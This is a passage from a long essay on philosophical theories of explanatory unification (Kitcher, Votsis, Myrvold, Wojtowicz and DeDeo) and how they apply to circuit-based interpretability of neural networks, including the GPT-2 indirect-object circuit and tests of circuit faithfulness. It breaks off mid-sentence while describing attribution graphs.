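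"God wants x to be F" seems to be a bad explanation because our only reason to believe it is that x is F. Schurz and Lambert (1994), in *Outline of a theory of scientific understanding*, offer a different theory of unification, which discounts circular support between beliefs. A similar argument in interpretability, "The model has a circuit for behaviour B; a circuit for B produces B; so the model does B", would cover every behaviour of every network. It explains something only if researchers can identify the circuit without relying on knowing that the model does B.

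### The dispute over neural networks

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that neural networks are explainable on four standard philosophical accounts of explanation. Their example is an 18-layer network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density and agreed with expert assessments 77 per cent of the time in testing. On the deductive-nomological account, we explain its classification of an image by deriving it from the pixel values, the network's weights and the rule that the network outputs the most probable class. On Hempel's account of statistical explanation, we explain its accuracy by citing the training procedure and the data. On Salmon's causal-mechanical account, we explain an output by identifying the causal processes and interactions that lead to it, such as the operations of each layer and the signals between nodes. On "new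 mechanist" accounts, we identify the entities involved and their activities, and nodes and signals are again sufficient.

All four explanations are very long, but Erasmus and colleagues defend an *indefeasibility thesis*, according to which adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon less explainable. A valid deduction remains valid if we replace one of its laws with several that jointly entail it, and a complicated mechanism is still a mechanism. Complexity does make an explanation harder to understand, but they treat understanding as separate from explainability.

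They also dismiss the worry that networks might be *nondecomposable*, meaning so complex that we cannot assume their parts interact linearly. Their reason is that we can describe any network in terms of entities and activities. This shows that the network has a mechanistic explanation, but not that the network is decomposable. Even if we list every node and signal, each node's effect may still depend on what all the others are doing.

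Prasetya (2022), in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, accepts what they say about the four accounts and replies that they left out Kitcher's. On Kitcher's account complexity does matter, because an explanation is supposed to derive a lot from a little. Prasetya then applies the criteria to the mammogram network:

- The network's conclusions cover a narrow range of phenomena, since it does nothing but classify breast tissue.
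- Its premises are stringent, since only numbers that correspond to pixels may fill the blanks.
- There are far too many premises, because they include the weight of every connection.

He concludes that the network does not give us unifying explanations unless we could derive all the weights from a smaller set of principles. He thinks the same is true of AI systems in general.

The point about range does not apply to a language model, which can add months, translate and write programs. The point about the number of premises is more interesting, because Prasetya counts premises where Kitcher counts patterns. Line 3 of the genetic pattern lists the alleles of every individual in the family tree, and Kitcher treats it as one line even if the tree has a thousand members. Counted the same way, "the weight of connection c is w" is one line, even if we have to fill it in millions of times. Prasetya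 says that joining many premises into one long conjunction would be gerrymandering. That seems right for an arbitrary conjunction, but the weights, like the alleles, all have the same form and enter the calculation in the same way. By Kitcher's count, then, the calculation of a network's output from its input may well be a single pattern.

Someone who wants to understand the network still has to accept millions of numbers as brute facts. Prasetya's argument therefore works better with Friedman's way of counting than with Kitcher's. It is also compatible with circuit research, which usually looks for a short list of claims that imply the outputs without implying the weights. The account of addition in Llama is a modest example. To find out whether AI systems in general lack such descriptions, researchers have to check one network at a time. In *Why Unification Is Conditional in Deep Learning*,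 Freeborn makes the related complaint that neither side of the dispute says when a network is unified.

### Explaining and explaining most unifyingly

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, concede that a long description of one network may explain only that network's outputs, and that adding it to our theories can leave them less unified. But in their view, a derivation from a less unifying set is still an explanation, though it may advance our understanding less. They say that a unificationist should agree.

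Kitcher's text does not support them on this. He says that a derivation is an acceptable explanation only if it belongs to E(K), the *best* systematisation of K. He needs this strict condition to handle a counterexample to the deductive-nomological model. Suppose a magician casts a spell on table salt, and we derive that it dissolves in water from the true generalisation that all hexed salt dissolves. The derivation is valid, but it does not explain why the salt dissolved. Kitcher can say that the derivation is not in the explanatory store, because a store that uses "all salt dissolves" covers both hexed and ordinary salt and is more unified. If less unified derivations also explained, he would have to accept the spell as a poor explanation of the dissolving.

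James Woodward, who wrote the article on scientific explanation in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects that this makes explanation "winner take all". Galileo's law explains facts about falling bodies even though Newton's theory unifies more, and Newton's theory still explains even though general relativity unifies more than it does. A theory of explanation should imply that the hexed salt derivation explains nothing and that Galileo's law explains something. Woodward thinks Kitcher's theory can include either a threshold for explanation or degrees of it, but cannot easily include both.

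Erasmus and Brunet are probably right about explanation but wrong about Kitcher. Their view sensibly amends his theory, but anyone who adopts it needs another way to exclude the hexed salt explanation. The amendment makes a large difference for circuits. On the winner-take-all view, an account of how a model adds months would stop explaining anything once somebody found a more unified account of its arithmetic. Circuit accounts could then never replace a unified explanation, since they would not be explanations at all. That would settle the question by definition, regardless of the accounts' content.

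Unifying power also fails to distinguish causes from effects, and *Explanatory Unification and the Problem of Asymmetry* (1992) argues that Kitcher's theory cannot avoid this problem. Woodward gives the example of the solar system. Newton's laws let us derive the planets' future positions from their present ones, and their present positions from their future ones. The two sets of derivations look equally unified, but we ordinarily think that only those that run forwards in time explain anything. Similarly, a researcher might find one uniform procedure for deriving a network's early activations from its later ones. Even if the procedure worked on every prompt, it would not explain why the early activations occurred.

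### Shared methods and shared explanations

Erasmus and Brunet also argue that research on neural networks is already partly unified because its methods apply to many networks. Their examples include gradient descent, the training procedure that repeatedly adjusts a network's weights to reduce its errors; architectures that work for many tasks; and approximating a network with a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions. They suggest that we can regard such methods as argument patterns, and that applying one pattern to many cases is what unification requires.

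But, as with activation patching, a technique can work on many networks without showing that they have anything else in common. If we approximate two networks with decision trees, we follow the same procedure twice but may get trees with no questions in common, in which case we would learn nothing about the second tree from the first.

Woodward distinguishes between unifying phenomena by classifying them in one scheme, by describing them with the same mathematics, and by showing that the same causes produce them. He thinks only the last has much to do with explanation. Lagrange's equations describe both gravitating masses and electric circuits, but they do not show that gravity and electricity are the same thing. Economical description is not enough either. If performance on ten intelligence tests fits a single statistical factor, we can derive all 45 correlations between pairs of tests from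 ten numbers and still not know what causes anyone to do well. Similarly, compressing a network's activations into a few dimensions does little to explain its behaviour until researchers find out what those dimensions do.

Gradient descent is the best of Erasmus and Brunet's examples, because it actually shaped every network trained with it. It might explain why different networks develop similar circuits. But to explain why one network classified one mammogram as "dense", we would still need to know how gradient descent changed that network's weights.

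Not everyone agrees that shared causes are the kind of unity that matters. *Unification and Understanding* (2022) holds that classification and shared mathematics also aid understanding, and that theories identifying common causes are not necessarily better than theories that are not unified. Even so, the benefits of sharing a technique need a separate defence. According to *Should attention be all we need?* (2022), many arguments for unification in the natural sciences do not transfer to machine learning, or do so only on assumptions that might be false.

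### Correct explanations that are not unified

Some correct explanations may not be unified at all. Roche and Sober give the example of a red rose and a red fire hydrant. The rose is red because of the pigments in its petals, and the hydrant is red because somebody painted it. If nothing connects these two facts, explaining why both objects are red takes two separate explanations. A theory that traced both to a single cause would be more unified but false.

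Gijsbers goes further and argues that some explanations make our view of the world *less* unified. Suppose doctors believe that one virus caused two patients' fevers, then discover that one patient has malaria and the other has pneumonia. The doctors now have two correct explanations instead of a single wrong one.

Kitcher could reply that his theory never requires anyone to accept false premises, so it gives no support to the imaginary virus. He answered a similar worry in 1995 by saying that scientists are forced to use several patterns when they recognise that no single pattern has true instances covering all the cases. This assumes that they can recognise such situations. With neural networks, they can often test this by altering a component that supposedly serves two behaviours and checking whether both change.

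If correct explanations can be disunified, two behaviours of a network may have two separate explanations. Researchers who have found a circuit for each behaviour, and have checked that neither circuit affects the other, should not conclude that they have missed a deeper account. Keeping the two circuit accounts separate would lose nothing, because there would be no unified explanation for them to replace.

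A unified account may still be necessary to explain a resemblance. Weber and Lefevere argue in *Unification, the answer to resemblance questions* that scientists do ask why things are alike, and that such questions have no proper answer without unification. For example, we might ask why Llama follows the same steps with months as with weekdays. The answer is that the same neurons do the adding. But if each circuit account lists its neurons, a reader can compare the lists and see that they match, so the separate accounts together contain this answer.

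It is less clear that they contain the right description of what the neurons do. Kitcher makes a related point about the noble gases, which hardly react with anything because their outer electron shells are full. A complete causal history of one encounter between a noble gas and another substance would mention the shells along with much else. Kitcher argues that we can pick out the shells as the important part only because we have a general theory of when elements combine. Similarly, a researcher who studied only months might describe Llama's 28 neurons as moving forward through the calendar, and one who studied only weekdays might describe them as moving through the week. Each description could be right about every input tested, but neither implies that the neurons will add 6 and 8 to get 14.

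## Measures of how far the parts of an explanation depend on each other

Friedman's test gives a yes or no for each law, and Kitcher's criteria rank whole sets of argument patterns, so neither measures how much the claims within a single explanation depend on each other. Philosophers have since proposed several measures, most of which use probability. Some compare the claims that make up an explanation. Others compare the facts it explains, measuring how much we could learn about one fact from another if the explanation were true.

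### Content parts

To measure links between the parts of an explanation, we first need to define a part. If a part were any weaker claim that follows from the explanation, and sharing a part were enough to link two claims, every claim would be linked to every other. This is because "A or B" follows from both A and B in standard logic. For example, the claim that Llama's neurons add and the claim that Elizabeth I's coronation fell on a Sunday both imply that at least one of them is true.

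Votsis (2015), in *Unification*, avoids this by using Gerhard Schurz's notion of a *relevant consequence*. A consequence is irrelevant if we could replace at least one occurrence of some part of it with any other sentence and still have a valid deduction. "A or B" is an irrelevant consequence of A, because any sentence could replace B. But q is a relevant consequence of "p, and if p then q". (The relevant entailment that Roche and Sober used to repair Friedman's theory is similar, but it excludes idle terms in the premises, not in the conclusion.) A *content part* of an explanation is a relevant consequence of it that does not relevantly entail the whole explanation.

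This definition rules out the trivial split that troubled Friedman, in which a law S is split into "P" and "if P then S". The conditional follows from S whatever P is, so it is not a content part of S.

The definition also excludes "if the inputs are months, the neurons add" as a part of "the neurons add", because the condition about months is unnecessary. However, it does allow single cases such as "the neurons add 6 to August" as content parts of the general rule, along with a long conjunction of such claims covering every month. A network accepts only finitely many prompts of a given length, so we can always restate a division by type of input as a division into lists of cases. Whether such a division is interesting depends on how the lists are connected.

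### Three kinds of connection

Votsis began with ad hoc hypotheses, which he compares to Frankenstein's monster because their parts do not belong together. One of his examples, adapted from Nelson Goodman, joins three truths: 8497 is not prime, the other side of the moon is not flat, and Elizabeth I was crowned on a Sunday. We could confirm any one of these without learning anything about the other two.

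On his account, two parts A and B of an explanation are connected if we can find a relevant consequence α of A and a relevant consequence β of B that meet at least one of three conditions:

1. α and β have a relevant consequence in common that is at least partly true.
2. One changes the probability of the other, so that $P(\alpha \mid \beta) \neq P(\alpha)$.
3. α and β together relevantly entail an atomic proposition that neither of them relevantly entails alone.

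We have to look at the consequences of A and B because two claims can be independent as wholes while parts of them are not. The probabilities are objective, such as real frequencies, so they don't depend on what anyone believes. An atomic proposition describes a state of the world that has no smaller parts. Without the restriction to atomic propositions, any two claims would meet the third condition, because together they entail their own conjunction.

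Votsis thinks that evidence for one part of a hypothesis supports another part only where there is a real connection in the world. This position lies between two extremes. At one extreme, evidence for any part of a hypothesis supports all of it, so a successful test of Llama on months would support any unrelated claim that someone had added. At the other, which Ken Gemes calls "content-cutting", evidence supports only the part it directly tests, so eleven successful tests on different months would give us no reason to expect success on the twelfth.

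The third condition matters most for circuits. Suppose that one attention head raises the logit for "Rome" whenever a second head is inactive, and that the second head is inactive on a certain prompt. Together, these claims imply that the first head raises the logit for "Rome" on that prompt, which neither claim implies alone. The claims have no content in common and may be probabilistically independent, so the first two conditions could miss the connection. A backup component, which takes over when another component fails, would be connected in this way to the one it replaces. More generally, the accounts of two circuits meet the third condition when one circuit's behaviour depends on the other's state and the accounts describe both the dependence and the state.

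Sometimes the connection between claims appears only when we group them. The account of how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 contains one claim about each of two pathways and a third about the rule that combines them. If we treat "the model outputs 95" as atomic, no two of these claims entail it, since even the rule and one pathway together leave several numbers possible. Applying the third condition to the claims one against one therefore reveals no connection. To find it, we have to treat the two pathways as one part and the rule as another.

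We can sometimes accept connected parts of an explanation separately. In Kitcher's example of adiabatic expansion, the two laws meet the third condition when applied to a particular gas, yet physicists have separate evidence for each. So two circuit accounts can meet this condition without our having to accept them together. Anyone who accepts both accounts, and any rule for combining them, is also committed to whatever they jointly entail. The condition is better understood as a sign that a researcher who studies only one of the circuits will miss something.

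The second condition is closer to Friedman's notion of independent acceptability but much easier to meet, because evidence for one claim may make another slightly more probable without being nearly sufficient for accepting it.

### The ratio of disconnected pairs

To get from connections to a number, Votsis considers every way $i$ of distributing the content of an explanation Δ between two parts. For each, he counts the pairs of consequences, one from each part, and the number of those pairs that are disconnected. The "monstrousness" of Δ is the ratio

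$$\mu(\Delta) = \frac{\sum_i d_i}{\sum_i t_i},$$

where $d_i$ is the number of disconnected pairs and $t_i$ is the number of all pairs.

Suppose an invented explanation consists of three atomic claims, a, b and c, where a and b make each other more probable and c is independent of both. We can divide it into two parts in three ways. Separating a from "b and c" gives three pairs: a with b, a with c, and a with "b and c". Only a with c is disconnected. Separating b from "a and c" likewise gives one disconnected pair out of three. Separating c from "a and b" gives three pairs, all disconnected. In total, five of the nine pairs are disconnected, so the ratio is 5/9.

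The degree of unification is roughly 1 minus this ratio, but Votsis first drops the condition about shared content and requires that the two members of a pair not overlap. He does this because unifying means bringing different things together, and repeating a claim doesn't. If overlap were allowed, a claim paired with itself would also meet the second condition, since its probability given itself is 1. Measures of *coherence*, which philosophers use for sets of beliefs or testimonies, reward repetition, because two witnesses who say the same thing agree perfectly. In my invented example no claims overlap, so the degree of unification is 4/9.

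We can drop shared content even though the same 28 neurons appear in the accounts of both months and weekdays. We can state once what the neurons do, and state separately how the model converts months and weekdays into numbers. The third condition then connects the claim about the neurons to each conversion claim, because we need these claims together to derive the outputs.

Because the measure runs over every division of the same content, the wording of an explanation does not affect its score. "Ravens 1 to 100 are black" scores the same as a list of a hundred claims about single ravens. *Unity As An Epistemic Virtue* treats this as a requirement. It argues that logically equivalent theories must unify evidence equally well, and that the leading Bayesian accounts fail here because they depend on how a theory divides into components. Votsis's measure meets the requirement, so it gives a unified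 explanation and a set of circuit accounts the same score if their content is exactly the same. It therefore cannot detect any unity lost merely by writing the explanation as a list.

One of Votsis's arguments also seems to prove too much. He holds that the list of black ravens is highly unified because any two of its claims entail that there are at least two black ravens. He grants that this conclusion is not atomic, but says that some part of it must be. It is hard to see which part, since "there is a black raven" already follows from one claim alone. If the argument works, it also applies to unrelated circuits, because "this circuit adds months" and "that circuit adds weekdays" jointly entail that at least two circuits add. Votsis uses the same reasoning to argue that Maxwell's theory unifies different kinds of electromagnetic wave. The theory surely does unify them, but this argument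 does not convincingly show why.

Votsis concedes that his measure is hard to use, because even a small comparison involves many objective probabilities, most of which we do not know, but he says a partial score is often enough to tell which of two hypotheses is more unified. He also suggests running simulations with known connections to find out when simpler measures agree with his. For a network, the number of comparisons is also a problem. With one atomic claim for each of Llama's 28 neurons, there are over 134 million ways to divide the claims in two, and about 36 quadrillion pairs to check.

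Votsis's second condition applies only to probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. A researcher can estimate such probabilities for neuron activity by running a network on thousands of prompts and recording how often two neurons are active together. But a claim about the network's fixed weights is either true on every run or false on every run, so its frequency is 1 or 0. Any connection between claims about the weights of a single trained network therefore has to come from what the claims jointly entail.

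### Facts that carry information about each other

Myrvold, in *A Bayesian Account of the Virtue of Unification* (2003), measures how a hypothesis relates the facts it is supposed to explain. He starts with the information that one fact gives about another. Given background knowledge $b$, this is

$$I(p_1, p_2 \mid b) = \log_2 \frac{P(p_1 \text{ and } p_2 \mid b)}{P(p_1 \mid b)\,P(p_2 \mid b)}.$$

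It is zero if the facts are independent, and positive if learning one makes the other more probable. The degree to which a hypothesis $h$ unifies the two facts is the amount of information that we gain by assuming $h$:

$$U(p_1, p_2; h \mid b) = I(p_1, p_2 \mid h \text{ and } b) - I(p_1, p_2 \mid b).$$

Myrvold's main example is the motion of Mars. Seen from Earth, Mars takes 1.88 years to travel round the zodiac, and about every 2.14 years it appears to stop and move backwards for a while. Ptolemy explained the backward motion by supposing that each planet rides on a small circle, whose centre moves along a larger circle around the Earth. In the bare outline of his system, the speed on the small circle is a free choice, so the first number is no guide to the second. In Copernicus's system, Mars appears to move backwards when the Earth overtakes it. The Earth goes round once a year and Mars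 makes 1/1.88 of a circuit in that time, so the Earth laps Mars every

$$\frac{1}{1 - 1/1.88} \approx 2.14 \text{ years}.$$

Anyone who accepts the outline of Copernicus's system and knows the first number can calculate the second. Copernicus's outline therefore unifies the two facts, while Ptolemy's does not.

Myrvold proves that this kind of unification adds to the evidence for a hypothesis. If we measure support by the logarithm of the factor by which evidence raises a hypothesis's probability, the support from two facts together is the support from each separately plus U. The proof does not assume that nature is simple. For a mere conjunction of two independent facts, U is zero, because assuming the conjunction makes both facts certain, so learning one cannot make the other more probable.

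Marc Lange objected in 2004 that what matters is whether a hypothesis gives the facts a common origin, and that the bonus does not measure this. Myrvold (2016) replies in *On the Evidential Import of Unification* with an example about coins. You receive two identical records of ten coin flips. One hypothesis is that someone flipped a fair coin ten times and copied the results into both records. Another is that the records come from two separate fair coins. A third is that they come from two separate fair coins whose results happened to match. On the first hypothesis, either record determines the other, which gives 10 bits of information. The same is true on the third, although it gives the match no common origin.

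The evidence therefore favours the first and third hypotheses over the second by the same factor, 1,024. They do not end up equally credible, because the third began 1,024 times less probable than the second, and the evidence only brings it level. Lange's example contrasts Einstein's hypothesis that light comes in quanta with the hypothesis that light merely behaves as if it did, by coincidence. Myrvold treats this example the same way. He and Lange do not disagree if Lange means that Einstein's hypothesis is more credible overall, but if Lange means that the evidence raises its probability by a larger factor, his claim contradicts the probability calculus.

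This reply seems right about evidence, but it shows why U is a poor guide to whether an explanation can be split. Suppose a model makes the same peculiar errors when it adds months and when it adds weekdays. A single circuit might do both tasks, or two separate circuits might happen to produce the same errors. Both hypotheses get the same value of U if only the model's outputs are considered. But damage to the single circuit should affect both tasks, while damage to one of two separate circuits should affect only one. U can reflect this difference only if researchers make these alterations and include the results among the facts to be unified.

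Schupbach, in *On a Bayesian Analysis of the Virtue of Unification* (2005), proves that Myrvold's account and a similar one by Timothy McGrew rest on the same inequality, and answers several supposed counterexamples. Forster, in *Discussion*, agrees that Myrvold has captured something important about unified theories but thinks predictive accuracy explains its value better than confirmation does. Castellani, Dardashti and Dawid, in *Unification and Surprise*, argue that Myrvold defines evidence too narrowly and should include observations from outside a theory's intended domain. For a circuit account of how a model handles months, such observations might include how the model handles musical notes.

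### Unification in bits

Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, use the same ratio of probabilities to describe what people value in explanations. They treat an explanation E as something that assigns probabilities to possible data $x_1, \dots, x_n$, and divide the logarithm of the probability of all the data into two terms:

$$\log P(x \mid E) = \sum_i \log P(x_i \mid E) + \log \frac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}.$$

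The first term, *descriptiveness*, is how well E predicts each item separately. The second, *co-explanation*, is how much better it predicts them as a pattern. Both depend on the data that we actually observe. *Unification* is the co-explanation that we should expect if E is true:

$$\text{Unif}(E) = \mathbb{E}_E\!\left[\log \frac{P(x \mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i \mid E)}\right].$$

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, adopt the formula for mechanistic interpretability, as one of the virtues by which researchers should compare explanations.

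Consider an explanation on which two outputs of a network are each "yes" half the time, and agree 90 per cent of the time. The two ways of agreeing have probability 0.45 each, and the two ways of disagreeing have probability 0.05 each. If the outputs were independent, all four combinations would have probability 0.25. So

$$\text{Unif}(E) = 0.9 \log_2 \frac{0.45}{0.25} + 0.1 \log_2 \frac{0.05}{0.25} \approx 0.763 - 0.232 = 0.53 \text{ bits}.$$

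Other explanations of the two outputs give different values. In this table, *power* is the descriptiveness expected if the explanation is true, and *precision* is power plus unification.

| What the explanation implies about the two outputs | Power | Unification | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is 50/50, and they are independent | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| Each is 50/50, and they agree 90% of the time | −2 | 0.53 | −1.47 |
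| Each is 50/50, and they always agree | −2 | 1 | −1 |
| Both are certain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi write the expectation over possible data, whereas Wojtowicz and DeDeo take it assuming that E is true. If the two outputs actually agree only half the time, averaging over their actual behaviour gives the explanation in the second row a score of about −0.74 bits. The score then depends on the world as well as the explanation, although Ayonrinde and Jaburi class unification as a virtue that does not depend on data. With E assumed true, the score is never negative, and it fits their description better.

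Even that version depends on how we describe the outputs. We could record the first output and whether the second agrees with it, which gives the same information as recording both outputs. Under the explanation in the second row, the outputs agree with 90 per cent probability whatever the first output is, so the two new records are independent and unification falls from 0.53 to zero. Power rises by the same amount, and precision does not change. Wojtowicz and DeDeo make this point with a patient's temperature and blood oxygen, and say that we evaluate explanations relative to a usually stable set of variables. Interpretability has no such stable set, because a researcher may describe a network's activations by neurons or by directions that cut across them, and two quantities that are closely related in one description may be independent in the other.

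### Explanations that predict every output

The last row of the table matters most for circuit accounts. If an explanation predicts every output with certainty, the joint probability of the predicted outputs is 1 and so is each separate probability, so the ratio is 1 and its logarithm is zero. The formula gives this result whatever the explanation contains and however many outputs there are. Wojtowicz and DeDeo note in passing that co-explanation needs data that could vary, and Myrvold makes the same point about facts that a hypothesis entails.

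A rule for adding any two numbers from 0 to 99 therefore scores zero, and so does a table of all 10,000 sums. An explanation that specifies the network's output probabilities exactly still scores zero when the network samples from them separately on each run, because the samples are then independent of each other.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi judge that a complete record of a network's calculation on each input does not unify, because it treats all the inputs independently. The record also fails to unify under the formula, but for a different reason, and so does a short rule that covers every input. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give induction heads as an example of what they hope to find. These are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, and a model seems to reuse them in many tasks. Induction heads are unifying because the same components appear in the explanations of different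 tasks, but the formula does not measure this overlap.

Shared uncertainty is how much someone who accepts the explanation but has not seen the outputs could learn about one output from another. Two outputs have shared content when the explanation derives both from the same premise. Either can occur without the other. The coincidence hypothesis about the coins has shared uncertainty but no shared mechanism, and the rule for addition has a shared premise but no uncertainty.

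Suppose a model does addition with months and with weekdays, and its sums on each task are too high by a fixed amount, equally likely to be 0, 1, 2 or 3. If one adder handles both tasks, a researcher who measures the error on months also learns the error on weekdays, so the explanation scores 2 bits. If each task has its own adder and the two errors are independent, the score is zero. Now suppose she measures the shared adder's error, finds that it is 1, and adds this to her explanation. The score of the single-adder explanation drops from 2 bits to zero, although the network has not changed and the explanation still implies that disabling the adder would disrupt both tasks.

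Myrvold faces the same problem in comparing Copernicus's and Ptolemy's planetary systems. Once astronomers fill in all the periods and positions, both systems entail the observations, and neither makes one observation informative about another. He therefore compares the systems before those values are filled in. Our researcher could likewise score her explanation as it stood before she measured the error, but the score would depend on which quantities she chose to leave unspecified.

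## What a circuit account claims and how well it can be established

All of these measures take the claims in an explanation as given, but with a neural network, researchers have to establish the claims first. Someone who gives a circuit account claims to know which components produce a behaviour and what each of them does, and implies that the rest of the network matters little for it.

### The indirect-object circuit

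Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each, completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences built from 15 templates, the logit for the right name exceeded the logit for the other name by 3.56 on average, and was higher in 99.3 per cent of cases. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports 79.7 per cent accuracy for the same model on the same kind of prompt. The difference must come from the choice of sentences or the scoring rule, so an account of "the task" describes the model's behaviour on one set of prompts scored in one way.

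Wang and colleagues propose that 26 of the attention heads carry out a simple procedure: find the names, discard any name that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. In the example, it works like this:

1. At the second "John", *duplicate token heads* attend to the first "John" (they give it a high weight) and add its position to the residual stream. *Induction heads* supply the same information by another route, with the help of *previous token heads*, which have copied information about "John" to the word after it.
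2. At the end of the sentence, *S-inhibition heads* (S stands for "subject") attend to the second "John", pick up this information and pass it on in a form that makes later heads attend less to "John".
3. *Name mover heads*, also at the end of the sentence, attend to the earlier names and copy whatever they attend to into the output. With "John" suppressed, this is mostly "Mary".

The circuit also has *negative name mover heads*, which lower the logit of the name they attend to, perhaps as a hedge against confident mistakes. Its *backup name mover heads* take over the copying if someone disables the regular name movers.

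The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with *path patching*, a form of activation patching that changes only chosen routes through the network. They replaced a head's output with its output on a sentence containing three unrelated names, but only where that output fed directly into the logits or into another head they had already identified.

Path patching shows that a head matters and where its output goes, but not what the head does, so Wang and colleagues tested that separately. To check that the name movers copy names, they calculated what each would output if it attended to a single name. That name was among the top five tokens over 95 per cent of the time, compared with under 20 per cent for an average head. They also tested whether the duplicate token and induction heads pass on which name is repeated or where it first occurred. Replacing these heads'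 outputs with those from sentences with a different position signal produced at least 88 per cent of the drop in logit difference caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Using outputs from sentences with a different name in the same place produced less than 8 per cent of that drop, so the duplicate token and induction heads evidently pass on the position.

Other parts of the account have less support. Wang and colleagues do not know why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do, and they did not study the MLPs. Knocking out all the MLPs after the first layer destroys the behaviour, so the 26 heads explain it only if we take the MLPs for granted.

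If the model discards repeated names, as the account holds, it should also do worse on sentences outside the test set in which both names occur twice. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. This is a success for the account, although Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these examples without knowing the circuit.

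### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues also tested the circuit as a whole, using three criteria. Let $M$ be the full model, $C$ the circuit, and $F$ the average amount by which the correct name's logit exceeds the other name's. To run $C$ alone, they replaced the output of every head outside $C$ with that head's average output over sentences with three unrelated names. $M \setminus K$ is the model with the set of heads $K$ knocked out in the same way.

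*Faithfulness* requires that the circuit perform about as well as the model, so that

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

is small. It was 0.46, or 13 per cent of the model's 3.56, which is why people often describe the circuit as recovering 87 per cent of the model's performance.

A faithful circuit can still be a misleading explanation. Imagine that a model contains two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, and answers correctly if either of them works. $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful, but someone who knows only about $C_1$ will wrongly expect the behaviour to disappear when she removes it. *Completeness* therefore requires that

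$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

be small for every set $K$ of heads in the circuit. If we propose $C_1$ as the circuit and choose $K = C_1$, nothing is left of the circuit but the model still works, which exposes the omission.

*Minimality* excludes idle heads. For every head $v$ in the circuit, there must be some set $K$ of other heads in it for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

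is large. The set $K$ is there because of redundancy: the heads in $C_1$ make a difference only once we knock out $C_2$.

Each head in the real circuit had an effect of at least 1 per cent of the original logit difference for some choice of $K$. Completeness was harder to check, because 26 heads have about 67 million subsets. When Wang and colleagues knocked out random subsets or whole classes of heads, the circuit and the model behaved similarly. But when they searched step by step for the worst subsets, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference, so the account is badly wrong about the effects of some knockouts.

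The three criteria can also conflict, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that it is not always possible to satisfy them all. In Wang and colleagues' results, for example, a smaller circuit without the negative and backup name movers had a faithfulness gap of only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the larger circuit. But the smaller circuit diverged from the model much more when they knocked out random subsets or whole classes of heads. Including these name movers, which affect the model's behaviour, made the circuit more complete but less faithful. Completeness also requires backup heads that do little while the rest of the circuit is working, and a search for the smallest adequate circuit would leave them out.

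### Stricter tests and other ablations

Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar criteria into statistical tests:

- *Equivalence.* On a random prompt, the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to score higher than the other.
- *Independence.* If we knock out the circuit, the score of what remains should be statistically independent of the full model's score on the same prompts.
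- *Minimality.* Removing any connection from the circuit should typically change its score more than removing a connection that someone added at random.

The tests covered two circuits written into a model by hand and four discovered in trained transformers.

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hand-written circuits | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction (continuing repeated text) | fail | pass | pass |
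| Docstring (completing code documentation) | fail | fail | pass |
| Indirect object | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-than (choosing a later year) | fail | fail | fail |

These results are weaker evidence against the circuits than they seem. A circuit that always scores very slightly below the model fails the equivalence test completely, even though it might explain the behaviour well. Shi and colleagues also found that the discovered circuits were far from random parts of the network. But a circuit that passes the equivalence or independence test may still depart from the ideal in ways that more data could reveal.

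The indirect-object circuit passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test but failed Shi and colleagues', probably in part because the two tests treat redundancy differently. Shi and colleagues remove one connection from an otherwise intact circuit, so a connection with a working substitute counts as unnecessary. Wang and colleagues could disable the substitute first. Whether a backup belongs in a minimal circuit depends on whether we want to explain only what the model normally does or also what it would do if damaged.

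Results depend on the method of ablation too. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that researchers have to make:

- how finely to divide the network
- whether to alter components, single connections or longer paths
- whether to substitute zeros, averages, noise or values from another prompt
- whether to do this at every token position or only at some
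- whether to damage a normal run or repair a damaged one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

No two of the earlier studies it compares made all six choices the same way. For the substitute, Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences with three unrelated names, because averages over ordinary test sentences would have kept the information that some name occurs twice. The 87 per cent was therefore measured with one particular substitute. High scores for two circuit accounts do not establish that we can combine them into one explanation if the scores were measured with different substitutes.

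Token positions also matter. In *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) point out that existing automatic methods for finding circuits assume a circuit is the same at every position. In the indirect-object circuit, duplicate token heads act at the second "John" and name movers act at the end of the sentence, so a list of heads without positions omits part of the procedure.

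### Explaining one prompt at a time

A newer method explains a single output on a single prompt rather than a whole task. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build an *attribution graph*, a diagram of the features that were active on the prompt and how much each contributed to the others and to the output.

The researchers first train a large set of artificial features, called a *cross-layer transcoder*, to reproduce the outputs of the model's MLPs. The training penalises having many features active at once, which tends to make individual features easier to interpret. Substituting these features for the MLPs gives a *replacement model*. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement predicted the same next token as the original on half of a varied set of prompts.

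Since half is not enough, they then adapt the replacement model to the prompt they want to explain. They fix the attention weights and rescaling factors at the values that the original model produced on that prompt, and add whatever correction the features need to reproduce its activations. The output now matches exactly, by construction. It also becomes possible to write a feature's input as a simple sum, in which feature $s$ contributes

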